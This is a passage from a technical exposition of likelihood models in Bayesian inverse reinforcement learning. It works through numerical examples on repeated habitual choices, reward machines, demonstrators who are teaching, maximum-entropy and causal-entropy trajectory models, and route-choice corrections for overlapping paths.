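where $\varepsilon$ is this period's shock and $\varepsilon'$ the next one. Besides shocks that persist, the formula rules out shocks that affect the next observed state, for example a mechanic's private warning that makes a manager replace an engine and would also have predicted its breakdown.

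### Scattered observations

Once the history has dropped out, the order of the observations no longer matters. Write $n(s,a)$ for the number of times the demonstrator took action $a$ in state $s$. The logarithm of the likelihood is then

$$\ln P(D \mid R) = \sum_{s,a} n(s,a)\, \ln P(a \mid s, R) + \text{constant}$$

and each observation adds its own amount to the log-odds between two rewards. In the five-step walk with one slip, at $\beta = 1$, two steps right from cell 2 add 0.47 each to the log-odds of "cell 5 pays" over "nothing pays". The step left from cell 3 subtracts 1.04, and the steps right from cells 3 and 4 add 0.50 and 0.53. The total is about 0.92, which is the 2.5 to 1 found earlier.

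An observer can therefore use a recording with missing steps, or ask an expert what she would do in a few chosen states. Active methods often work this way, and *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) writes the likelihood as a product over the pairs in the data. The observations can also come from different environments. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) let the learner pick the maze for each new demonstration. They compute separate Q-values for each maze and multiply the resulting likelihoods, reasoning that the trajectories are independent given the reward and the mazes. The product is still valid when the learner chooses each maze based on earlier demonstrations, because the choice depends on the reward only through data the learner already has.

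*APReL* (2021), a software library for learning rewards from preferences, makes the same assumption about whole demonstrations. It multiplies their probabilities and lets the designer choose how to model each one.

Missing frames lose some information. Suppose the camera records the walker in cell 2 and, three steps later, in cell 5, but none of her actions. She must have stepped right three times, so the two sightings together favour a reward in cell 5 by 4.5 to 1. The product has no recorded actions to multiply, so it gives 1 to 1. This makes the observer too cautious, which is usually a smaller problem than the overconfidence that comes from treating dependent actions as independent.

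### An unknown that every step shares

If the observer does not know $\beta$, the actions are not independent, because each one is evidence about how reliable the demonstrator is. Suppose $\beta$ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 3, and the demonstrator repeatedly chooses between two actions whose values differ by 1. She picks the better one with probability 0.55 if $\beta$ is 0.2 and 0.95 if it is 3, or 0.75 on average. Multiplying this average gives ten correct choices in a row a probability of $0.75^{10}$, about 6%. The correct probability is 31%, found by multiplying separately for each $\beta$ and then averaging. After ten correct choices, the probability that the eleventh is also correct rises from 75% to 95%.

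Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis handled this by putting a gamma prior on a single coefficient for the whole record. Their sampler draws a reward and a coefficient together, then multiplies the action likelihoods over the steps. Lerner's *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) replaces the constant with a function of the state, so a person can be reliable in some states and careless in others.

However, a shared coefficient can only make a demonstrator more or less accurate. The softmax still gives equally good actions equal probabilities, so no value of $\beta$ describes the commuter who always passes the pillar on the left.

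### Twenty repeats of one decision

Two staircases lead out of a station. On any given day, a commuter takes the left one with probability 0.6 under reward A and 0.4 under reward B, so one use of the left staircase favours A by 1.5 to 1. If she takes it twenty days in a row, multiplying the daily ratios gives $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300 to 1.

If she decided on the first day and never reconsidered, the observer has seen one decision, and the correct odds are 1.5 to 1. For an intermediate case, suppose that on each later day she reconsiders with some fixed probability and otherwise repeats what she did the day before.

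| Probability of reconsidering each day | Odds for A after 20 days on the left staircase |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3,300 : 1 |
| 50% | 19 : 1 |
| 10% | 2.2 : 1 |
| 0% | 1.5 : 1 |

The odds fall quickly if the commuter does not reconsider every day. If she reconsiders half the time, she makes about ten fresh decisions in twenty days, and ten independent decisions would give odds of about 58 to 1. The correct odds are only 19 to 1, because an unbroken run of the same choice is evidence that she reconsidered less often than usual.

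Overcounting does the most harm when the habit goes against the reward. If A is true and she decides only once, there is a 40% chance that she settles on the right-hand staircase. If she does, the observer's odds reach 3,300 to 1 in favor of B, and watching her for another month makes the error worse.

Counting each distinct pair once would be right for the commuter with a fixed habit, but in other cases it would discard the frequencies that measure the action gap. Ninety steps right and ten steps left from the same cell would count the same as one of each. Collecting more varied data is a better remedy. Twenty commuters seen once each provide twenty separate decisions, unless they copied each other. Changing the environment may also make a person decide afresh. Kleine Buening and colleagues had a different reason for choosing new mazes. An expert who always walks to the nearest goal never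 reveals the other goals, however often she repeats the same maze.

Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that the twenty commuters share one reward function. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) drops that assumption by giving each demonstration its own reward and policy, connected only by a shared prior.

### One policy per person

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, built dependence between actions into the demonstrator model. Their opening example is a commuter who takes route A for four days although route B is shorter. Under the usual models, her past choices have no bearing on her next one once her goal is known, so the forecast for the fifth day is the same as for the first. They proved this for the model that scores whole trajectories by their total reward. It also holds for the softmax over $Q^*$, because in both models a single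 policy generates the behaviour.

Their alternative applies the exponential to policies. A person draws one policy $\pi$ and keeps it, with probability

$$p(\pi \mid R) \propto \exp\big(\beta J(\pi)\big)$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total reward. A base distribution sets how the policies are weighted before the reward comes in. Laidlaw and Dragan used one with a concentration parameter of 0.2, which favours people who do nearly the same thing every time they are in the same state. The observer uses $p(\pi \mid R)$ as a prior and updates it after each action. This is the integral of Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis with a different distribution inside.

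We can work out the model exactly for two routes and one choice per day. Suppose $\beta$ times the difference in expected return between always taking B and always taking A is 2. Under the model, the probability of taking A is 20% on the first day, 71% after one day on A, and 93% after four days on A.

Repeated choices then no longer make the observer certain of the reward. Suppose the observer does not know which route is better and considers two mirror-image rewards. One day on A favours, by 3.9 to 1, the reward under which A is better. Further days on A, however many, cannot raise the odds above $e^2$, about 7.4 to 1. An observer who multiplied by 3.9 for each of twenty days would reach odds of about 800 billion to 1.

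In larger problems the distribution over policies has no manageable formula. Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that takes the state and a list of random numbers and outputs action probabilities, so each list stands for one person's policy. They trained it to produce policies that earn a high return and differ from one another. For the cooking game Overcooked, they sampled 50,000 policies, generated one episode from each, and trained a second network to predict the next action from everything earlier in the episode.

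They first tested the model on simulated people fetching apples in a small grid with an obstacle. Each simulated person had a preferred side of the obstacle and took it with a fixed probability between 50% and 100%. The policy model predicted the consistent people best. It also outperformed the trajectory model on people who picked a side at random each trip, because the simulated people never turned back halfway and the trajectory model assigned some probability to their doing so.

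The more informative test used recordings of real people playing Overcooked, in which two players cook and deliver soup. The reward was known, and each game lasted about three minutes. In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann-rational model predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. The policy model predicted them nearly as well as a network trained to imitate other people's games, despite using no human data beforehand.

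Most of the recorded actions were "stay", in which the player does nothing. When Laidlaw and Dragan removed these actions in an appendix analysis, the Boltzmann-rational model improved but remained behind the other two. A version of the policy model with no reward had looked nearly as good as the full one, mainly because it predicted "stay" so often, and it did badly without those actions. The results therefore support combining a known reward with a memory of the player's habits, but the comparison with random guessing overstates how poor the Boltzmann-rational model is.

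Laidlaw and Dragan argued that a model which predicts behaviour better should also lead to better reward learning, but they did not infer any rewards and left this to future work. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, had already shown that this does not always follow. They constructed nine observations and two models of how two hidden causes produce them. One model makes the observations four times as probable as the other does, but after applying Bayes' rule, it gives the true causes a joint probability of 0.125, against 0.148 for the model that predicts worse. (The printed proof has an extra factor of 2/3 in the last figure, but the claim holds.) A demonstrator model can predict behaviour better by capturing details that don't help distinguish one reward from another.

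### Rewards that depend on the past

Even when the demonstrator has no habits or biases, the record may omit something her reward depends on. Suppose the walker repeatedly fetches coffee from cell 1 and carries it to cell 5. She walks left through cells 2, 3 and 4 with empty hands and right through them with a cup. If the observer records her cell and step but not the cup, half her recorded steps in those cells go left and half go right, and a reward of zero everywhere fits those proportions exactly.

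*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) extended the standard likelihood to such cases. It represents the reward with a reward machine, a small automaton that reads labels such as "coffee" or "office" as the demonstrator reaches them. Each label moves the machine to a new internal state and produces a reward that depends on the state it was in. A delivery to the office earns a reward only if the machine has read "coffee" first.

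For each action, the observer records the demonstrator's location and all the labels she has met so far. The observer then runs these labels through each candidate machine to find its internal state at that moment. Location and internal state together form a Markov state, so the softmax and the product apply again. The same recorded step may belong to different states under different candidate machines. In the coffee example, the true machine splits cell 3 into two states, and the walker behaves consistently in each.

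Averaging reward machines makes little sense, so Topper and colleagues searched for the single most probable one by simulated annealing, a random search that becomes more selective over time. They tested this in three grid worlds. In one, the expert has to recharge without touching lava or arriving wet. In the other two, it has to bring coffee to an office, and the harder version has two coffee machines, one of which gives a more valuable cup. Topper and colleagues then trained a learner on the inferred reward machine and compared its average reward with the expert's.

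| Task | Recorded steps | Expert | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 25,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Coffee | 10,000 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Two kinds of coffee | 30,000 | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The learner did better than the expert on the coffee tasks because the expert was deliberately noisy and the learner was free to optimise. The tests were small, and Topper and colleagues gave the program the number of internal states and the possible reward values in advance. They also made no direct comparison with the nearest earlier method, which would have taken weeks or months to set up.

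They divided the log-likelihood by a temperature because, with $\beta = 50$ and thousands of steps, similar machines had such different likelihoods that the search got stuck and the prior hardly counted. The temperature was 200 in the recharging task when they compared the final candidates, so the 25,000 recorded steps carried about as much weight as 125. This would also reduce the overcounting of a habit, but it discounts every observation equally, so twenty separate commuters would count the same as twenty repeats by one commuter.

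*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) examines how much of a reward machine can be recovered from behaviour. It assumes that the observer knows the optimal policy for each location and each sequence of labels up to a certain length, and proves that a finite length is enough to recover the machine, up to a class of machines that this information cannot distinguish. That length depends on the number of locations and on an upper limit for the number of internal states.

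### Demonstrators who are still learning

Adding the missing information to the state also works, in principle, for a demonstrator who is learning. A newcomer to the station may try the left staircase on Monday and the right one on Tuesday to find out which is faster, and then always use the left one. Under the standard likelihood, her choice on Tuesday looks like a mistake or evidence that she likes the right staircase, although it made sense given what she knew that morning.

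Her action depends on the past only through her beliefs at time $t$, written $b_t$, so the observer can multiply the probabilities $P(a_t \mid s_t, b_t, R, \beta)$. Rawat and Rust make the same point about economic models in which people pay to acquire information: when choices repeat, the state must include the person's current beliefs. To work out $b_t$, the observer has to know what she has seen, how she learns from it and what she believed at the start, or else average over the possibilities. None of this is needed under the fixed policy that Ramachandran and Amir assumed.

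### Demonstrations meant to teach

A person who knows that somebody is learning from her may choose her actions for what they reveal. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, modelled this in a paper first presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2016. Their observer uses the standard softmax and product to calculate $P(R \mid \tau)$, the posterior probability of a reward after seeing the trajectory $\tau$. The teacher prefers trajectories that make the observer believe the true reward:

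$$P_{\text{show}}(\tau \mid R) = \frac{P(R \mid \tau)^k}{\sum_{\tau'} P(R \mid \tau')^k}$$

A larger $k$ means that she chooses more carefully. We cannot split the trajectory's probability into one factor per step that depends only on the current state, because whether a step is worth taking depends on what the earlier steps have already made clear.

In the first experiment, 60 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Half of them had to reach the right goal, and the other half had to show a partner which goal it was. Two of the goals could be reached either by a route that could be mistaken for the start of a trip to another goal or by an unambiguous one. For each of these two goals, people in the showing group took an unambiguous route in an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for people who only had to reach the goal.

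In the second experiment, another 60 people crossed a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour could be safe or could lose them points. People who were showing a partner which colours were safe revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others, and collected as much reward. The pedagogical model predicts this looping because of the independence assumption. An observer who multiplies over steps counts every pass over an orange tile as new evidence that orange is safe, so a teacher can give stronger evidence by crossing the tile again.

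Ho and colleagues also gave both sets of trajectories to a standard algorithm that finds the reward with the highest likelihood and does not model teaching. It recovered the true rewards better from the trajectories of the people who were showing.

Telling the learner that the person is teaching goes a step further, and it can mislead the learner if the person is not. Milli and Dragan tested this assumption and give an example. A robot is learning whether it may walk on the grass, and it sees a person take the pavement. If grass is allowed, a person who is just walking takes either way with equal probability, so this choice favours "grass is forbidden" by only 2 to 1. A teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed, so a robot that assumes a teacher becomes certain that grass is forbidden. If the person was just walking, the robot may well be wrong.

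They proved that, in any game where the person and the robot share the same payoff, a robot that takes a teacher literally does at least as well as a robot that mistakes an ordinary person for a teacher. The proof compares both with a literal robot watching an ordinary person. The literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with an ordinary person, by the definition of a teacher. A robot that expects teaching cannot do better with an ordinary person than the literal robot does, because the literal robot's response to that person is already the best one.

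Milli and Dragan then used the data from the coloured tiles to measure how often each robot identified the true reward among eight possible ones. The literal robot did better with ordinary demonstrators, as expected. It also did slightly better with the people asked to teach, though that difference was not statistically significant. Only 70% of these people fitted the teacher model better than the ordinary one. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught and the rest did not, the accuracy of the robot that used the teacher model fell to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed.

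This mixture explains only part of the result, because the robot that expected teaching still did better in the simulation. Real teachers must also depart from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify. An observer who does not know whether a demonstrator is teaching is therefore safer using the ordinary product than a model of teaching, even though the product is an inaccurate model of how a teacher chooses.

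## Scoring whole trajectories: maximum-entropy likelihoods

The product over state-action pairs treats a trajectory as a series of separate choices. But a driver may pick a complete route from a map and follow it, and an observer could then score the whole route as one choice. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) proposed such a likelihood, in which a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its total reward. They derived it from what an observer knows about the demonstrator, without any theory of how people err.

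### Matching the demonstrator's averages

Ziebart and colleagues describe each path $\tau$ by a list of features $f_\tau$, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. They assume the path's total reward is a weighted sum $\theta \cdot f_\tau$ with unknown weights $\theta$. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng showed in 2004 that a learner whose paths match the demonstrator's average features also gets the same average reward, whatever the true weights are. The learner therefore only has to match those averages, but many different behaviours do that.

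Suppose that three routes to work cross 0, 1 and 2 toll bridges, and that a driver pays 0.5 tolls a day on average. She could take the free route and the one-toll route half the time each, or the free route on 75% of days and the two-toll route on the rest. Each explanation excludes one route, but the average gives no reason to exclude any. The principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957, picks the distribution with the highest entropy, $-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\ln P(\tau)$, among all those that match the average. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability over the routes $\tau$.

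To maximise the entropy under these constraints, attach a multiplier to each: the weights $\theta$ for the average features, and a number $\mu$ for the requirement that the probabilities add up to one. Setting the derivative with respect to $P(\tau)$ to zero gives

$$-\ln P(\tau) - 1 + \theta \cdot f_\tau + \mu = 0$$

and therefore

$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\tau}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{\theta \cdot f_{\tau'}}$$

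For the driver with the tolls, the solution is 61.6% for the free route, 26.8% for one toll and 11.6% for two, with a weight of $-0.83$ per toll. Each extra toll multiplies a route's probability by 0.43. The weight was introduced to enforce the average, but it can be read as a reward because the exponent is a sum over the path. The rationality coefficient does not appear separately because the weights absorb it.

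Unlike the exponential in Luce's rule or the Gumbel model, which describes the person choosing, this one describes an observer who knows only a few averages and assumes nothing more. The derivation doesn't guarantee that the model is right about the driver. It would be wrong if, for example, she pays two tolls on the one day in four when she is late.

Using the formula as a likelihood in Bayes' rule assumes that the demonstrator draws whole paths at random, with equal probability for paths of equal reward. For $n$ demonstrations with average features $\tilde f$, the log-likelihood is $n\,[\theta \cdot \tilde f - \ln Z(\theta)]$, so for a given $n$ the posterior depends on the demonstrations only through their average features. The driver who mixes the free route with the one-toll route therefore produces the same posterior as the driver who mixes it with the two-toll route, provided they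 give the same number of demonstrations and their average features match.

The gradient of this log-likelihood is $n$ times the difference between the average features in the demonstrations and the average features expected under the model. The log-likelihood has a single peak when transitions are deterministic, and the log-posterior still has a single peak after adding a Gaussian prior on the weights. The Boltzmann-rational likelihood is not guaranteed to have a single peak, because each Q-value contains a maximum over later actions.

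### One normaliser for all paths

The Boltzmann-rational likelihood divides by a separate sum in each state, over the actions available there. The maximum-entropy likelihood divides once, by a sum over every path the demonstrator could have taken. Listing those paths is hopeless on a real map because their number grows exponentially with length, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the sum backwards. The destination gets $Z_s = 1$. Every other state then gets

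$$Z_{s,a} = e^{r(s)}\, Z_{s'}, \qquad Z_s = \sum_a Z_{s,a}$$

where $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to, and the probability of an action is $P(a \mid s) = Z_{s,a}/Z_s$.

Multiplying these action probabilities along a path cancels every $Z_s$ except the first, which leaves $e^{\theta \cdot f_\tau}/Z$. The trajectory model is therefore a product of per-state choice probabilities, with $\ln Z_s$ as the soft value of state $s$. Gleave and Toyer prove this equivalence for any deterministic environment. So we cannot tell from a record of routes whether the driver chose the whole route in advance or chose each turn as she reached it, valuing the roads ahead by their soft values. Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood differs only in how future rewards enter the value of an action.

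The equivalence weakens when rewards are discounted. Gleave and Toyer recover it only by raising the probability of the action at step $t$ (counting from zero) to the power $\gamma^t$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the tenth action then counts as 0.39 of an observation. The weighted product is no longer a probability of the data, so an observer who wants a proper Bayesian posterior has to choose between the unweighted product of action probabilities computed from soft values and an exponential in the discounted total reward.

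Summing over all paths can also give long detours surprisingly large weight. Suppose that at every junction one street leads to the driver's destination and two others lead to further junctions of the same kind, and that each street has a reward of $-1$. The sum over all paths from a junction satisfies $Z = e^{-1}(1 + 2Z)$, so $Z \approx 1.39$, and the driver takes the direct street with probability $e^{-1}/1.39 \approx 26\%$. She drives 3.8 streets on average, although one is enough. Under the Boltzmann-rational likelihood with $Q^*$ and $\beta = 1$, she takes the direct street 58% of the time.

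If each street has a reward of −0.5, the sum of the path weights is infinite, because each additional street multiplies a path's weight by 0.61 but doubles the number of paths. Ziebart and colleagues warn that this can happen even when every reward is negative. In their experiment, they summed over a fixed class of reasonably good paths, which sped up the computation and limited the number of loops.

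### Two routes that share a first step

Ziebart and colleagues compare the models on an example with three paths from A to B, all with the same reward. Path 3 leaves A by its own road, while Paths 1 and 2 share a road out of A that later forks. The maximum-entropy model gives each path a probability of 1/3.

The per-action model gives each of the two roads at A a probability of 50%, because the best routes along them are equally good. At the fork, it splits the shared road's 50% equally, so paths 1 and 2 get 25% each, while path 3 gets 50%. The probabilities also depend on the direction of travel. If the three paths leave B by separate roads, a driver going from B to A chooses among all three at once and takes each with probability 1/3.

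Ziebart and colleagues call this label bias, a term from work on models that label sequences, such as the words of a sentence. The per-action model compares paths 1 and 2 with each other at the fork but compares neither directly with path 3, so the best path need not be the most probable. If paths 1 and 2 are each worth 0.5 more than path 3, the per-action model with $\beta = 1$ gives each a probability of 31% and gives path 3 38%. Under maximum entropy, paths 1 and 2 get 38% each and path 3 gets 23%.

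They attribute the problem to normalising separately in each state. That diagnosis is incomplete, because a driver who chooses by soft values also normalises in each state and shows no label bias. The soft value of the shared road includes both routes it leads to, whereas $Q^*$ depends only on the better one.

Whether the split of 50, 25 and 25 percent is a defect depends on how the driver chooses. If she decides at each junction and sees two equally good roads, she has no reason to prefer the one that forks later, so the split describes her correctly. A driver who compares all three routes on a map may well take each a third of the time.

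The map reader's maximum-entropy rule becomes implausible as the shared road splits into more lanes. If it splits into ten equally good lanes just before B, the rule gives the shared road a probability of 91%. This is the red bus/blue bus problem again, because the ten lanes are hardly ten different options. The per-action model stays at 50%, although duplicate actions within a single state still distort its probabilities.

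Researchers who forecast traffic face the same choice. In their recursive logit model, a driver picks one road segment after another, and *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (2019) shows on small networks that the model is equivalent to a softmax over all complete paths. The recursive model is practical because it doesn't need a list of candidate routes. Models that choose among whole routes do need one, and *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) notes that their estimates can be sensitive to how the analyst builds it.

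But these researchers regard equal shares for overlapping routes as an error. *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020) corrects it by lowering a path's utility according to the sets of options met along it. If the penalty at each junction is $\kappa$ times the logarithm of the number of options, paths 1 and 2 lose a factor of $2^\kappa$ in probability relative to path 3. At $\kappa = 0$ each path gets 1/3, and at $\kappa = 1$ the shares are 25, 25 and 50 percent, which is the split that Ziebart and colleagues call a bias.

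Another correction depends on how much road the routes share. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022) describes the path size logit, which it calls arguably the most common route choice model, as a softmax that penalises routes for sharing segments with others. In the usual version, a segment that two routes share contributes half its length to the size of each. If paths 1 and 2 share half their length, each has size 0.75 and path 3 has size 1, so the choice probabilities are 30, 30 and 40 percent. They approach 25, 25 and 50 percent as the fork moves towards B, and 1/3 each as it moves towards A. This seems closer to how people see routes than either extreme.

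An observer who assumes the wrong model of how a driver chooses will mistake an effect of the road layout for a preference. If the driver chooses junction by junction but the observer assumes maximum entropy, the observer will infer from the 50% for path 3 that it is worth $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ more than each of the others. If the driver chooses from a map but the observer assumes $Q^*$, the observer will infer from the 33% that path 3 is worth 0.69 less.

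### Taxi trips in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues compared the models on real driving. They recorded the positions of 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, more than 100,000 miles in all, and matched the traces to a road network of over 300,000 segments. They split the traces wherever a taxi stopped, which gave about 13,000 trips. They discarded the roughly 30% that were too short, too noisy or too circular, trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the remaining 7,403.

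Each route had 22 features, which counted its miles by type of road, speed and number of lanes, and its turns of each kind. Each model predicted a route from the start and end of a test trip.

| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips with at least 90% shared | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
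| Per-action, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | -7.91 |
| Per-action, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | -6.85 |

Maximum margin planning, an earlier method, looks for a reward under which the demonstrated route scores higher than every other route by a margin. The per-action model is the Boltzmann-rational likelihood. The second row for this model uses its learned costs to predict the lowest-cost route instead of the most likely one.

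The maximum-entropy model scores best on every measure, and the differences are statistically significant, but the improvement in predicted routes is modest. Its routes share 6.4 percentage points more distance with the real routes than the fastest routes do, and the per-action model already achieves 4.9 of those points. The results also come from a single 2008 dataset of professional drivers in one city, who know the streets unusually well.

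The log probabilities differ more. On a typical trip, the maximum-entropy model gives the real route about 2.9 times the probability that the per-action model does. Part of this gap may come from the set-up, since a model that sums over a restricted class of good paths assigns no probability to bad ones, and the paper does not explain whether the per-action model had the same restriction. The paper also describes the log-probability measure as an average over training trips in one place and over withheld trips in another.

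The per-action model's log-likelihood can have several peaks, so its fit may have stopped at a lower one, which might explain some of its worse performance. The results show that the model giving equal probability to routes with equal reward predicted somewhat better in this network, but they don't establish which model describes how taxi drivers decide.

The trajectory model can also score an unfinished trip. If a driver has travelled from A to B, the probability of each possible destination $d$ is proportional to its prior probability times $Z_{B \to d}/Z_{A \to d}$, where each $Z$ sums over the paths between the two places. Moving west makes eastern destinations less probable because the remaining paths to them have low reward. This calculation uses Bayes' rule to infer a goal under a known reward, the same problem Baker and colleagues gave their participants with the moving dot.

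### When chance decides part of the path

Roads lead where the map shows, but many actions have uncertain outcomes. For these, Ziebart and colleagues multiply the exponential of each path's reward by the probability of its transitions:

$$P(\tau \mid \theta) \approx \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\tau}}{Z(\theta)} \prod_t T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and a demonstrator chooses between a sure reward of 1 and a fair coin that pays 0 or 2. Both are worth 1 on average, so the softmax over $Q^*$ gives each a probability of 50%. In the formula above, the sure option has weight $e^1 \approx 2.72$ and the gamble has weight $\tfrac12 e^0 + \tfrac12 e^2 \approx 4.19$, so the gamble's probability is $4.19/6.91 \approx 61\%$. The gamble gets more weight because the exponential makes its good outcome count for far more than its bad one.

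The approximation started from a more careful construction, in which every coin is tossed before the demonstrator moves, so each action has a settled outcome. The observer applies the maximum-entropy model to those outcomes, then averages over the tosses. In the example, she gambles 73% of the time when the coin will pay 2 and 27% when it will pay 0, which averages to 50%. Although this average looks sensible, it assumes that she knows how the coin landed before she chooses.

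Computing this for many coins is intractable, so Ziebart and colleagues assumed that randomness has little effect on behaviour and that the normaliser is the same for all outcomes. But in the example, the normaliser is 10.1 for one side of the coin and 3.7 for the other. The table gives the probability of choosing the gamble when the coin is fair and when the chance of winning is small.

| Model | Fair coin, 0 or 2, against a sure 1 | 1% chance of 10, otherwise 0, against a sure 1 |
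|---|---|---|
| Softmax over $Q^*$ | 50% | 29% |
| Coins tossed in advance | 50% | 28% |
| Approximation of 2008 | 61% | 99% |

The long shot is worth 0.1 on average, a tenth as much as the sure option, but the approximation predicts that she almost always takes it. Gleave and Toyer give an example of a worse error. A safe route reaches a goal worth 1 in two steps, while a shortcut reaches it in one step half the time and otherwise loses 100. If the discount factor is below about 0.31, the shortcut is more likely under the model, even though its average return is $-49.5$. They describe the model's agent as able to choose its outcomes at a "log cost".

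The formula also treats luck as evidence about the demonstrator's reward. Suppose the observer doesn't know whether heads pays 2 and tails pays 0, or the reverse. She sees the demonstrator take the gamble and the coin land heads. The choice is equally probable in both cases and the demonstrator had no control over the coin, so the odds should stay even. The 2008 formula instead gives odds of $e^2$, about 7.4 to 1, that heads pays 2.

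### Entropy without foresight

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, removed the foresight. They kept the requirement to match average features but maximised a different quantity, the causal entropy:

$$\sum_t H(A_t \mid S_{1:t}, A_{1:t-1})$$

Each term measures how unpredictable an action $A_t$ is given only the states so far and the earlier actions. The ordinary conditional entropy would condition each action on every state in the record, including later states that the action helped bring about. The distribution with the most causal entropy is a softmax in each state over Q-values that satisfy the soft Bellman equation from Rust's model, here without a discount. That equation averages over the possible next states, so the gamble is now worth its average of 1, and she takes it half the time. She takes the long shot 29% of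 the time, the same as with $Q^*$, because no further choice follows the gamble.

In the 2008 algorithm, the observer exponentiates the value of each outcome and then averages, which makes the coin worth $\ln 4.19 \approx 1.43$. The causal version averages first and then exponentiates. The two models agree when each action has only one possible outcome, as for a driver on a fixed map, because the order then makes no difference.

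Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called the original 2008 argument for random environments heuristic and replaced it with a proof. They let $q(\tau)$ be the product of the starting probability and the transition probabilities along a path. Among all path distributions that match the average features, the 2008 formula gives the one closest to $q$ in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another.

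The proof makes the formula exact, but the fault remains because the path distribution can still depart from the environment's transition probabilities. In the example, the model predicts that the coin pays 2 in 88% of her gambles. If we also require every transition to keep its true probability, the divergence from $q$ becomes the average of $\sum_t \ln P(a_t \mid s_t)$. This is the negative of the causal entropy, so minimising the divergence maximises the causal entropy. Both models therefore minimise the divergence from $q$, but only the causal one is limited to behaviour that a person could produce.

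Snoswell and colleagues also found that the published algorithms only approximate the required averages, and Ziebart confirmed this to them. The group's own algorithm is exact, accepts demonstrations of different lengths, and recovered rewards better in their experiments.

In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues justified their model with a guarantee about prediction. The maximum causal entropy distribution minimises the worst-case expected log-loss over all demonstrators whose behaviour has the observed average features, provided that the observer knows the transition probabilities. Its exponential form doesn't explain why people stray from the best action. A psychological interpretation requires Rust's unobserved shocks.

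"Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy" tested the method on a simulated helicopter with random disturbances. The five demonstrations, each 100 time steps long, came from a hovering controller with noise added to its actions. Maximum margin planning did badly because no reward makes an optimal flight resemble these noisy ones. The controller learned by maximum causal entropy did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true costs, which is guaranteed when costs are quadratic and features are matched. The experiment did not include the 2008 model, so it doesn't measure how much maximum causal entropy improves on it.

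### Routes that are almost the same

Causal entropy leaves the problem of the ten lanes untouched, and for a robot arm the problem is worse, because the possible movements form a continuum. Some regions contain many similar movements, while a movement close to the limit of a joint has few neighbours. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed to divide each trajectory's weight by the amount of company it has:

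$$P(\tau) \propto \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} s(\tau, \tau')}$$

The similarity $s(\tau, \tau')$ is largest for two trajectories with the same features and falls off along a bell curve as the features diverge. The width of the curve determines how different two trajectories must be to count as separate options, and the method sets it by fitting a density to sampled trajectories. The idea comes from the attribute rule of Gul and colleagues, in which a person first chooses a property and then an option that has it. In this model, people make errors when choosing between kinds of behaviour, and the variants within a kind share its probability.

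To test LESS, Bobu and colleagues asked people online to choose a path around an obstacle on a grid. One group of 40 people saw a left path and a right path of equal length, plus a poor path that served as an attention check, and 47.5% went left. Another 37 people saw the same choice with two more right paths of the same length. The trajectory softmax predicts that the share going left falls to 23%, while LESS predicts that it stays at 47.5%. The observed share was 41%.

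The observed share differed significantly from the softmax prediction but not from the LESS prediction ($p = 0.4$). But with 37 people, the share has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, and the prediction of 47.5% comes from a sample hardly larger. The extra paths may have drawn a few people to the right, so the data are also consistent with a partial correction.

The test also depends on what counts as similar. Bobu and colleagues assigned the left path a density of one and each right path a density of three. Had they computed similarity from length and number of turns, all four paths would have counted as identical, and LESS would have made the same prediction as the softmax. The modeler therefore still has to decide which options are distinct, but now does so by choosing features.

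The choice of likelihood changes what an observer learns. Suppose the observer compares a person who values the left path 1 more than the right with a person who doesn't care, and sees one choice of left in the version with three right paths. Under the softmax, this choice favors a preference by 1.9 to 1, because a person who doesn't care would go left only a quarter of the time. Under LESS, it favors a preference by about 1.5 to 1. In simulations with known rewards, Bobu and colleagues inferred the reward more accurately with LESS, and they report more robust inference from people's demonstrations on a robot arm with seven joints.

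### A plan and its execution

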